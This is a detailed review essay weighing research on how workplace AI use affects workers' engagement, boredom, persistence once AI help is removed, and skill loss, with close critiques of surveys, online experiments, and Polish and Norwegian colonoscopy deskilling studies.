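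In the ratings that Ranjit and colleagues collected, the tasks least exposed to AI were those that workers associated with relationships and time spent with people. If AI takes over more of the computer work, the remaining job could be more sociable, provided the employer does not use the saved hours to cut staff or add files.

### Engagement, enjoyment and burnout

In two of the Chinese surveys, the one of university teachers and one of knowledge workers, people who worked more closely with AI were more engaged. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (Sun, Hu and Su, 2026), the survey of knowledge workers, questioned 516 people three times in early 2025. Those who collaborated more with AI found their work more meaningful and had more confidence in their own ideas, and these feelings accounted for part of the link between collaboration and engagement.

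Wang and Li found that heavier AI use was associated with a small later decline in intrinsic motivation, or enjoyment of the work (−0.11), and with slightly more burnout (0.11). Both results are fragile. Adding AI use to their statistical model raised the share of variation in later burnout that the model explained only from about 73.6% to 74.5%. The plain correlation between AI use and later enjoyment was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, and the decline appeared only after they adjusted for the other factors in the model.

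The same person could become more engaged in their work while enjoying it less. In research on work motivation, engagement depends more on believing that the work matters than on finding it interesting. A claims handler who uses AI to settle twice as many claims for people with flooded homes may find the job more worthwhile, even if she misses puzzling over the photographs. This is a guess, because no study has tracked both beliefs about the work's importance and interest in it among the same AI users over time.

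Burnout may come from what people do with the time AI saves them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a mid-sized technology firm for eight months. According to Digital Watch's *AI adoption leaves workers exhausted as a new study reveals rising workloads*, staff chose to use AI, then took on extra tasks and worked faster without being forced to, and became more tired. If this account is right, an employer could protect people's choice over whether to use AI and still see them wear themselves out.

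### Why the surveys can disagree

The first difficulty is that people who feel capable may adopt AI sooner. PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* describes general-population research in which people who felt competent in their own lives were more willing to delegate tasks to AI. The preprint *Predicting Technology Acceptance* uses need satisfaction to predict whether people intend to use an AI assistant, which reverses the direction the hospital survey assumes. If confident staff are the first to use AI, a survey will find that users feel competent even if AI has had no effect on how competent they feel.

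Selection can also make AI look harmful. In Wang and Li's main model, employees who were more burnt out at the first survey used AI more a month later (0.14). Exhausted people may turn to AI to lighten their workload. The evidence is weak, because the link shrank to 0.07 in a second version of the model and could then have been due to chance. Still, an employer who finds that the heaviest AI users are the most tired should consider whether tiredness led them to use AI before concluding that AI tired them.

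A survey can partly deal with selection by asking about the outcome at the start and adjusting for it. Most did not.

| Study | Surveys | How it measured AI use | Adjusted for earlier answers on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Healthcare Professionals Use AI* | Two, a month apart | "I depend on medical AI to help me with work-related tasks" | No |
| Watermann and colleagues | One | Patterns of use, such as solving problems | No |
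| Sun and colleagues, teachers | Three, over about a month | "AI participates in my decision-making process" | No |
| Sun and colleagues, knowledge workers | Three, over about a month | Ratings of collaboration with AI | No |
| Wang and Li | Two, a month apart | "I use AI to accomplish most of my job functions" | Yes |

Wang and Li's survey is the only one in the table that adjusted for earlier answers, and it gave the least favourable result, which is a reason to discount the positive findings somewhat. The negative finding isn't fully reliable either, because the survey spanned only a month, the employees were a convenience sample, and adjusting for earlier answers does not remove every difference between heavy and light users.

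Another difficulty is that the same person rates both her AI use and her feelings about work. Someone who tends to agree with statements, or who is enthusiastic about technology, will score high on both. A month between the surveys reduces the effect of a passing mood but not of a lasting attitude. The hospital survey made this bias harder to rule out by mentioning AI in the outcome questions, for example by asking whether work had become more interesting since AI was introduced.

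Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying people by occupation instead of asking them about their AI use. HRD's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science* reports that Luca Stella and colleagues compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI and found little evidence that AI had lowered well-being on average. Physical health had, if anything, improved slightly. But exposed occupations include people who hardly use AI, which dilutes any effect.

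Finally, samples mix people who chose to use AI with people whose employers pushed them to use it. The theory predicts that the two groups will feel differently about the same software, since being made to use a tool can frustrate the need for autonomy even if the tool is good. Clinicians had much discretion over how they used the hospital tools, whereas the Danish company set expectations and measured progress against them. Surveys that recruit only current users also miss people who tried AI and stopped using it, or who left their jobs because of it.

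### What randomised rollouts have measured

Randomly assigning who gets AI avoids selection bias, but few workplace trials have measured how staff experience their jobs. In the largest completed trial, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave a generative AI tool to half of 7,137 knowledge workers across industries and used software records to track how work patterns changed over six months. Workers with the tool changed activities they could alter on their own, but not those that required coordination with colleagues. The records don't show whether workers felt freer or more alone.

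Some of the best evidence on strain comes from clinicians. In a randomised trial by Afshar and colleagues, which Consultant360 summarises, health professionals used software that drafts clinical notes from a consultation. They became less exhausted and less detached from other people, but their professional fulfilment did not increase significantly. This makes sense if the software mainly reduced paperwork, since that can give doctors more energy without making medicine itself more rewarding. An employer who measured only exhaustion could mistake the drop for a rise in fulfilment.

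Behaviour, such as quitting, can supplement questionnaires. Customer-support agents who received an AI assistant were less likely to quit, in an industry with high turnover. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied them, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that he did not know why, but guessed that agents enjoyed the job more when they solved problems faster and customers liked them. That would be a gain in competence and perhaps relatedness. But in the earlier call-centre survey by Van den Broeck and colleagues, autonomy was the need that predicted who stayed, and we cannot tell from the fall in quitting which need the assistant met.

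Under the Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing* project, researchers plan a much larger trial of an AI coaching tool, with 38,000 office employees in 96 countries. They intend to measure well-being and performance over the medium term, and to compare effects by age, gender, role and length of service. The trial's stated research questions do not include separate scores for autonomy, competence and relatedness.

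## Do people lose interest or give up sooner once AI help is removed?

A carry-over experiment avoids the selection problem in the surveys. Researchers first randomly assign some people to work with AI and others to work alone. Then everyone works alone, and the researchers compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference in this second stage that is too large to be luck must come from what people did in the first.

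The claims handler might spend her morning clearing files with the agent and her afternoon on a disputed claim that company rules bar the agent from handling. A carry-over experiment follows the same sequence, so it can test whether working with AI first makes people less interested in the unaided work that follows, or quicker to give up on it.

The cause of a difference between the groups is harder to identify. People who worked alone in the first stage got practice that the AI group missed, while the AI group lost a tool and moved from an easier task to a harder one. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary what the comparison group does in the first stage.

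### Interest and boredom after ChatGPT

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT on the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both tasks alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). The researchers assessed the work and asked participants about their sense of control, intrinsic motivation and boredom.

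ChatGPT improved people's work while they used it. Their performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and their emails were warmer. The improvement did not carry over to the task they then did alone. Few people would learn to write better from a single assisted email, so this isn't evidence of harm.

People who moved from ChatGPT to solo work felt more in control, but less interested and more bored. On average, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, while people who worked alone throughout stayed about the same. These figures come from the researchers' article for managers, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*.

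These percentages depend on where the ratings started. A half-point change is 11% of an interest rating of 4.5 but 20% of a boredom rating of 2.5, so the larger percentage for boredom doesn't necessarily mean a larger change. Percentages also can't be compared directly with the standard deviations that most other studies report.

### Why control and interest could move apart

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, people who regained control of their work did not regain interest in it. This fits poorly with a simple reading of self-determination theory, in which feeling autonomous supports intrinsic motivation. It doesn't refute the theory, because the experiments measured whether people felt they were the main agent of their work, which is different from endorsing it. For example, a participant who has to write the second email without ChatGPT controls every sentence but may not want to.

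Felt competence may also have fallen. Someone who has just produced a polished performance review with ChatGPT could feel clumsy when she writes alone. That loss could outweigh the gain in control, since intrinsic motivation was linked slightly more strongly to felt competence than to felt autonomy in the surveys that Hagger and McAnally Star combined. This is a guess, and testing it would require a separate competence score in the solo stage.

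Wu and colleagues argue instead that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it stimulating, so people feel disconnected from the work. This would explain boredom during the assisted task, but not during the solo task, when the demanding parts come back, unless people compare it with the easier one they have just finished.

Whatever the cause, an employer who asked staff only whether they felt in control would have seen an improvement even as staff lost interest.

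### Does any task feel dull after an easier one?

People may lose interest because the second task feels dull compared with the easier first one, in which case AI may have no special role. Help from a good template or a colleague could have the same effect. Wu and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out, because the comparison group did both tasks alone and so never moved from easy work to hard work. A better test would add a third group whose first task was made easier by something other than AI. If that group also became bored when the help stopped, the cause would be the ease of the first task. None of the later experiments described below included such a group, so this explanation remains open.

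The 11% drop in interest is a change from one task to the next, so its meaning depends on where people started. Suppose that people working alone rate their interest at 4.5 on both tasks. If ChatGPT users start at 5.0, an 11% drop brings them to about the same level as people working alone. If they start at 4.5, it brings them to about 4.0, which is below that level.

There is little evidence on whether AI raises enjoyment while people have it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who could use AI to study a topic and write an essay enjoyed the work 11% more than those who could not. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), students who had AI did not differ significantly in interest after their task from those who had other support or none. Each group had only 24 to 35 people, so the experiment could easily have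 missed a modest difference.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that when AI routinely finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take seconds, and working alone then feels like more effort. Each task they hand over makes the next one more tempting to hand over too. On this account, AI does harm through the contrast between working with it and working alone, and that contrast would grow with use. They did not test this mechanism directly, but they did test whether people give up sooner after having AI help.

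### Giving up on fractions

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 paid participants recruited online in the United States. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems and could skip any of them. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the last three problems alone. The researchers measured the share of those three that people solved and the share they skipped.

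| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / comparison group) | Skipped (AI group / comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 (could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The first result looks dramatic but has a selection problem. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with a few failed attention checks, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Because the exclusions removed the weakest people from the comparison group but left most of them in the AI group, some gap would have appeared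 even if using AI had no effect.

In the improved version, everyone attempted three easy problems before the AI was available. The researchers left out people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test, so losing something from the screen could no longer explain a difference between the groups.

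The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (about 0.2 standard deviations). The smaller gap was still unlikely to be chance, and a similar one remained among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping could easily have been chance. I therefore take the improved version as the better estimate for fractions. In it, people did somewhat worse alone after using the AI, and there was no clear sign that they gave up more often. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises the harm across the three experiments as about 0.42 standard deviations, but that figure is for reading, the smallest experiment.

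Even the smaller gap may reflect missed practice more than lost skill, since people are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. The comparison group had worked through 11 problems before the test, and one of the three test problems was a repeat of one of these. People who had solved it themselves had an advantage over people who had copied the answer.

### Reading, and the people who asked for answers

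In the reading experiment, participants read pairs of short texts and answered a multiple-choice question about each pair. After one trial question, the AI group had GPT-5 for five questions, then worked without it for three. The comparison group had a panel of reading tips instead, which also disappeared. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

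This is their clearest evidence that people give up sooner, and it extends the finding beyond arithmetic. But the 85 people in the AI group skipped only about 20 questions in total, compared with two or three for the 83 people in the comparison group, so a few impatient participants could have produced much of the difference.

In the improved fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who reported not using the AI solved 89%. The comparison group solved 77%. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that asking for answers lowered scores or that asking for hints was harmless.

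The result for the non-users shows why that conclusion is unsafe. Their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher than the comparison group's, even though both groups worked without AI and so had nearly the same experience. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, people who ignored the assistant were better at fractions or more motivated to do them. If so, people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less motivated from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems, but these are too few to reveal modest differences. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

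*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who chose to ask for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. People who struggle with puzzles are presumably more likely to ask for help, so the AI help may not have caused the difference.

### Assigning people to copy

Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning people a way to use the AI. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 students and early-career workers in China to write an essay in one of three ways. One group had to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes, another had to write down a position and an outline before the AI was unlocked, and the third had no AI. Everyone wrote a second essay without AI 15 to 20 minutes later, and raters scored it without knowing which group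 the writer had been in.

Among the 659 people in the main analysis, those who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower (0.28 standard deviations) on a seven-point scale for reasoning in the second essay than those who had never had AI. The result held when the researchers included everyone they had randomised and estimated the missing scores. People who had drafted their own position first did no worse than the group without AI.

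The experiment also partly tests whether practice explains the result, because everyone had written a short essay before the groups separated. If writing alone in the first stage had been useful practice, the group without AI should have improved. Its scores hardly changed (−0.02), while those of the people who had adopted AI text fell by 0.49. Copying seems to have made the next piece of writing worse, perhaps because people kept working in the same shallow way. Liu, Guo and colleagues still do not rule out practice, and they recommend adding a group that does an unrelated task in the first stage.

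They also measured interest, but before the solo essay, so their data cannot confirm the drop that Wu and colleagues found. The other 2026 experiments described here mostly retested performance. The evidence for a loss of interest therefore comes from four experiments by one team.

### When there was no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve for an imaginary boss, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without using AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had not, and among less-educated people, those who had used it did slightly better (0.17 standard deviations). However, they could repeat the assistant's diagnosis because the questions were about the same problem.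 The experiment does not show how hard they would have worked on a new one.

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students with AI access also wrote better essays without AI a week later, by 0.24 standard deviations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board-game experiment in which AI help improved play while it was available but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. The people who had received help still rated their success in those unaided rounds more highly.

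Incentives may explain some of the difference between these experiments. Liu and colleagues told people that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so skipping a hard fraction made sense for anyone who wanted to finish. Cruces and colleagues offered up to about $18 based on performance, including on the questions without AI, and Contractor and Reyes also tied students' rewards to how well they did. These incentives may have kept people trying. The tasks and the ways people used the AI also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. An experiment that varied the pay and kept the task the same could test it.

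### From fifteen minutes to months at work

Sessions of about 15 minutes are good evidence about what happens in the next few minutes, which matters for jobs where people switch between assisted and unassisted tasks during the day, as the claims handler does. They are weak evidence about what happens over a year of employment. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI. They note that the effects might fade within hours or build up with daily use, so a six-point gap after one session doesn't show how large the gap would be after a year.

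Employment also differs from these experiments in ways that could make people either more or less likely to persist without AI. A claims handler risks her reputation if she gives up on a file, and she may care about the family whose kitchen flooded, so she has reasons to persist that a participant paid to solve fractions lacks. But she also uses her agent every day and delegates much more than arithmetic, and her expectations of how long work should take have had far longer to shift.

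A few studies have run for longer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions one lasting several weeks, in which people's accuracy on new questions immediately after using AI declined from week to week. Their accuracy before each session of AI use did not detectably improve. These results are what we would expect if the after-effect grew with repetition, but one study is weak evidence.

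The longest removal of AI was in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. They found no difference in mood or hours worked, though two weeks should have been long enough to notice if losing AI made life dull or work harder to face. People who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI.

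Felt competence and felt autonomy did not differ between the groups at the end of the two weeks. Two weeks later, when people could use AI again, both were about 0.18 standard deviations higher in the two-week group, which had gone without it for longer. AI may have been lowering both feelings, but there are other possible explanations. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group, and both groups lost more people by the follow-up survey. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have missed it most.

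Zhao and colleagues also did not study work specifically. Their participants used AI for all kinds of everyday tasks and were not asked how interesting their jobs were, so their steady mood does not contradict the boredom that Wu and colleagues found. Participants may have felt more competent simply because they were satisfied at having managed without the AI, since nobody tested whether they had become better at what they did.

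## Do experienced workers lose skills they already had?

To find out whether people lose a skill built up over years, researchers need workers who were good at a job before the AI arrived and a record of how well they do it without help afterwards. Short experiments with fractions and essays can't show this, and few studies have both the workers and the record. In the best known, experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths less often on days without AI than they had before they started using it. A later study in Norway found no clear loss once the AI had gone, and in a randomised trial senior patent lawyers did better work without AI after three months of using it. Deskilling among experienced workers is a real possibility, but no study has yet shown it with a design that rules out other explanations.

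### How a skill fades

A skill weakens when people stop using it. *Ontological deskilling* gives the usual account in medicine, which is that doctors who hand a task to a machine get fewer chances to repeat it and to have their mistakes corrected, and their work changes from doing the task to supervising it. Similarly, a claims handler who approves forty proposed payouts a day gets almost no practice at working one out.

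People can also do worse without losing any skill, because they pay attention differently. Someone used to a system that flags whatever matters may start waiting for the flag, and may keep waiting when the system is off. They could still do the job as well as ever if they looked as hard as they used to.

Skill decay and a habit of waiting for the AI should follow different timetables. Decay should be slow, and reversing it takes practice. The habit could form in weeks and disappear soon after the AI is removed. Both lower the score on a test taken without the AI, so one test can't distinguish them, and the timing of a decline is often the best clue to its cause.

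Either kind of decline can reinforce itself. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had relied on automated software for years. Reliance made both the staff and the firm complacent, so people paid less attention to what the software was doing and made less effort to maintain their own competence, which made them more reliant. Better software doesn't solve this, because users stay alert when a tool fails every week but not when it fails once a year. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes how more reliable systems erode the abilities people need when those systems fail.

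### Pilots and accountants

Airlines automated their cockpits long before offices had AI, and pilots are the standard example of skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), however, found that automation had eroded manual flying skills. The comparison with office work is only an analogy, but if the pattern that Casner and colleagues found holds there, the claims handler would still be able to write a letter or add up a repair bill. But she would get worse at noticing that something about a file is odd, which is the skill she most needs for checking an agent.

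The case closest to office work is a Finnish IT services firm described in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). For over a decade, its accountants had used specialised software to handle depreciation, the yearly write-down of equipment and other assets. Finnish rules make this hard to do by hand because a company may write an asset down in its own accounts and postpone the same write-down for tax. If nobody reconciles the two sets of figures, the mismatch grows every year. The software reconciled them and filled in the tax forms.

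In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the staff. Some months later the accountants noticed that the balance sheet didn't add up. The old software had been allocating certain depreciation differences automatically, and nobody had done it for two years. The accountants had not known this step existed, so they had not asked for it in the new system. While using the old software, they had rarely opened its built-in explanations of how it worked, and they had paid little attention in seminars on changes to tax law because the software would handle the changes.

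Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case shows clearly how a loss can stay hidden while a system works, but it is thin evidence of how often that happens. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three people at the firm who had used both systems. One had lost know-how, another had never done the work by hand (an example of never-skilling), and the third was their manager. The researchers interviewed them but did not test them, so the evidence of what they used to know depends on their memory.

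### Detection rates in Poland

Colonoscopy, unlike accounting, has a routine measure of unaided skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 136 doctors in which patients of doctors with detection rates in the top fifth had a 48% lower risk of a cancer appearing between examinations than patients of doctors in the bottom fifth.

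*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were in a trial, the software switched on automatically for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

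Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma fell from 0.40 to 0.29, an odds ratio of about 0.73. After adjusting for which doctor did the examination and for the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

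Skills fading from disuse can't easily explain such a fast fall. The study counted 734 procedures with AI, about 39 per doctor, but each doctor had done thousands without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss ordinary trends as an explanation, but it counts equally against the idea that the doctors had lost their skill at spotting polyps.

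A change in attention is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. Two experiments lend this some support. In one, doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking polyps for them. In the other, people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support.

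### What else changed in Poland

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its national screening programme. The four centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully with or without AI, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload could have caused the fall.

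The patients also changed. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but its median age was three years lower, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, so they don't explain it. But the centres had no recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and patients from a waiting list may differ from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways.

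On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. The gap could be chance. If it is real, something may have been lowering detection on every day after the AI was introduced, such as the workload or the kind of patient. Budzyń and colleagues offer a different explanation that also fits the numbers. Randomised trials compare AI with unaided doctors, and they suggest that those doctors may already have been using AI and got worse, so the trials may overstate what the AI adds.

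The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped by 15.1 points among the five women doctors, from an unusually high 37.5%, and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, a drop that could be due to chance. It also fell furthest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand. Very high rates tend to fall back by chance, so some of this decline would probably have happened without the AI.

Finally, doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancers, for every hundred examinations. This is only partly reassuring, because the data are also consistent with a fall or a rise of nearly half.

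Doctors who wrote to the journal accepted the result more readily than Osmani did, and argued about what it means. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. In a reply printed beside the letter, the Polish team said their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

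*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that a before-and-after comparison can document a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or wider trends. The Polish centres randomised only which days had AI. Every doctor was exposed to it, so the study has no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI through the same busy winter.

### Detection rates in Norway

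In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of them were fairly new to the work, and whether newcomers learn from AI is a separate question. The other six were experienced, each having done more than 1,000 procedures before the study, so their results are the ones to compare with the Polish figures.

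| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked unaided | On days without AI, while using it on other days | After the AI had gone altogether |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 |
| Unaided afterwards | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
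| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Norwegian doctors' rate hardly changed. Three of the six found fewer polyps once they no longer had the AI and three found more, which is what chance would tend to produce. Pedersen and colleagues report seeing neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

However, the interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is wide. Starting from 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23.1%, and one of 1.12 a rise to about 30.7%. The Norwegian data therefore rule out a loss much larger than five points, but not one of three or four, which many hospitals would care about. The study was designed to detect a five-point improvement.

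The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate loss is compatible with both studies. The Norwegian odds ratio is about 1.35 times the Polish one, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.98 to 1.86. Since this interval includes 1, the difference between the studies could be due to chance, though there are several other possible explanations.

The Polish and Norwegian studies tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI a day after using it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had at least a few dozen unaided procedures in which to get back into practice. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian doctors had no days without AI during the middle phase, so the study can't show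 that their unaided performance had declined.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, which would make them unlikely to lose much skill by using it. They found polyps in 26.7% of examinations with it, no more than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some doctors may have distrusted the software, and report that some found its sound alert disturbing.

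The outcome measures differ too. The Norwegian clinics counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, and doctors judged the size by eye. The Polish doctors may have missed mainly smaller growths, since the number of advanced adenomas they found held steady. If so, the Norwegian figures would leave out part of any similar decline, though that part may matter less to patients.

The mix of patients also changed in Norway. In the last phase, 8.0% of the experienced doctors' patients had come for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, down from 11.4% in the first. About half of such patients have polyps, compared with about a quarter of those who come with symptoms, so this shift alone would lower the detection rate by roughly 0.8 points. The odds ratio of 0.93 adjusts for which doctor did the examination but not for this shift, so it may slightly exaggerate the loss. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian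 one had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use, though growing experience could have masked a loss of skill over that time. Sánchez (2026) appraised nine main studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning that searched the literature up to August 2026. Only the Polish study tested doctors without AI after they had used it routinely. Sánchez rates it a "signal", the label for results from single studies or from designs open to other explanations.

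### Lawyers, call centres and other work

The only randomised evidence on experienced professionals over months points towards a gain. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) reports a preregistered trial with lawyers at firms that draft patents for Google. The lawyers either worked as usual or received training and an AI drafting tool, which they used in their daily work. Both groups did test tasks at the start and again three months later, such as drafting claims for an invention and correcting flawed drafts. Independent experts scored the results without knowing who had the tool.

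*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that in a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not, while junior lawyers showed no gain on average. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to judge the AI's drafts and pick up good ideas from them. The trial had a control group, so a busy season or a change of clients can't explain the result. However, Google had people among the investigators and an interest in winning users for the tool. The lawyers were also trained to use it well, which many employers skip.

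Evidence from call centres is similar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant sometimes went down. Yao notes that during these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something from its suggestions. But speed is only part of the job, and the assistant had most helped novices and weaker agents, many of whom had little established skill to lose.

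The evidence of harm outside colonoscopy is weaker. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) examined AI planning software in radiation oncology, where specialists called dosimetrists work out how to aim radiation at a tumour. It reports a loss of skill in manual planning and in checking plans. Part of the evidence is an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch without AI. This illustrates the concern, but two people are too few to establish it, especially without a record of how they planned before. In software, the only evidence *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found was usage data and programmers' own reports.

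Many professionals believe AI is eroding skills, or fear it will. In a US survey mentioned by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The Finnish accountants worried much less while their software worked, although at least one of them had more reason to worry. Neither colonoscopy study measured how competent the doctors felt, so we don't know whether those whose detection fell had noticed.

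### Which lost skills matter if the AI is always there?

A lost skill matters if someone would need it when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and would have no time to relearn it. A hospital could respond to the Polish result by leaving the AI on every day, and an insurer could do the same with its claims agent. If the AI were always available and always right, losing a skill it replaces would not harm patients or customers. Yao accepts this for routine work but argues that it does not hold where the tool is weak or missing. Van de Sande and colleagues take a similar position on medicine, arguing that reallocating skill becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to keep the abilities people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

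In colonoscopy, the ability to notice an ordinary polyp in plain view matters mostly when the AI is off, but other skills matter even when it is on. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose every fold of the bowel. It also has more trouble with serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to miss. According to Spadaccini and colleagues, these lesions may account for as many as 35% of colorectal cancers, and the systems' training data may have included too few of them. The Polish study's detection rate excluded the main type of serrated lesion. When other doctors raised this in the journal, the Polish team agreed that the loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. If so, the study did not measure the part of the skill that patients most need doctors to keep.

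The accountants had time to relearn what they had forgotten. They studied the regulations, copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic, wrote manuals for one another, took courses and paid the old supplier for advice. The loss still cost the firm money and left errors in its accounts. Pilots with a failed instrument have only minutes to respond, so they must already have the skills they need.

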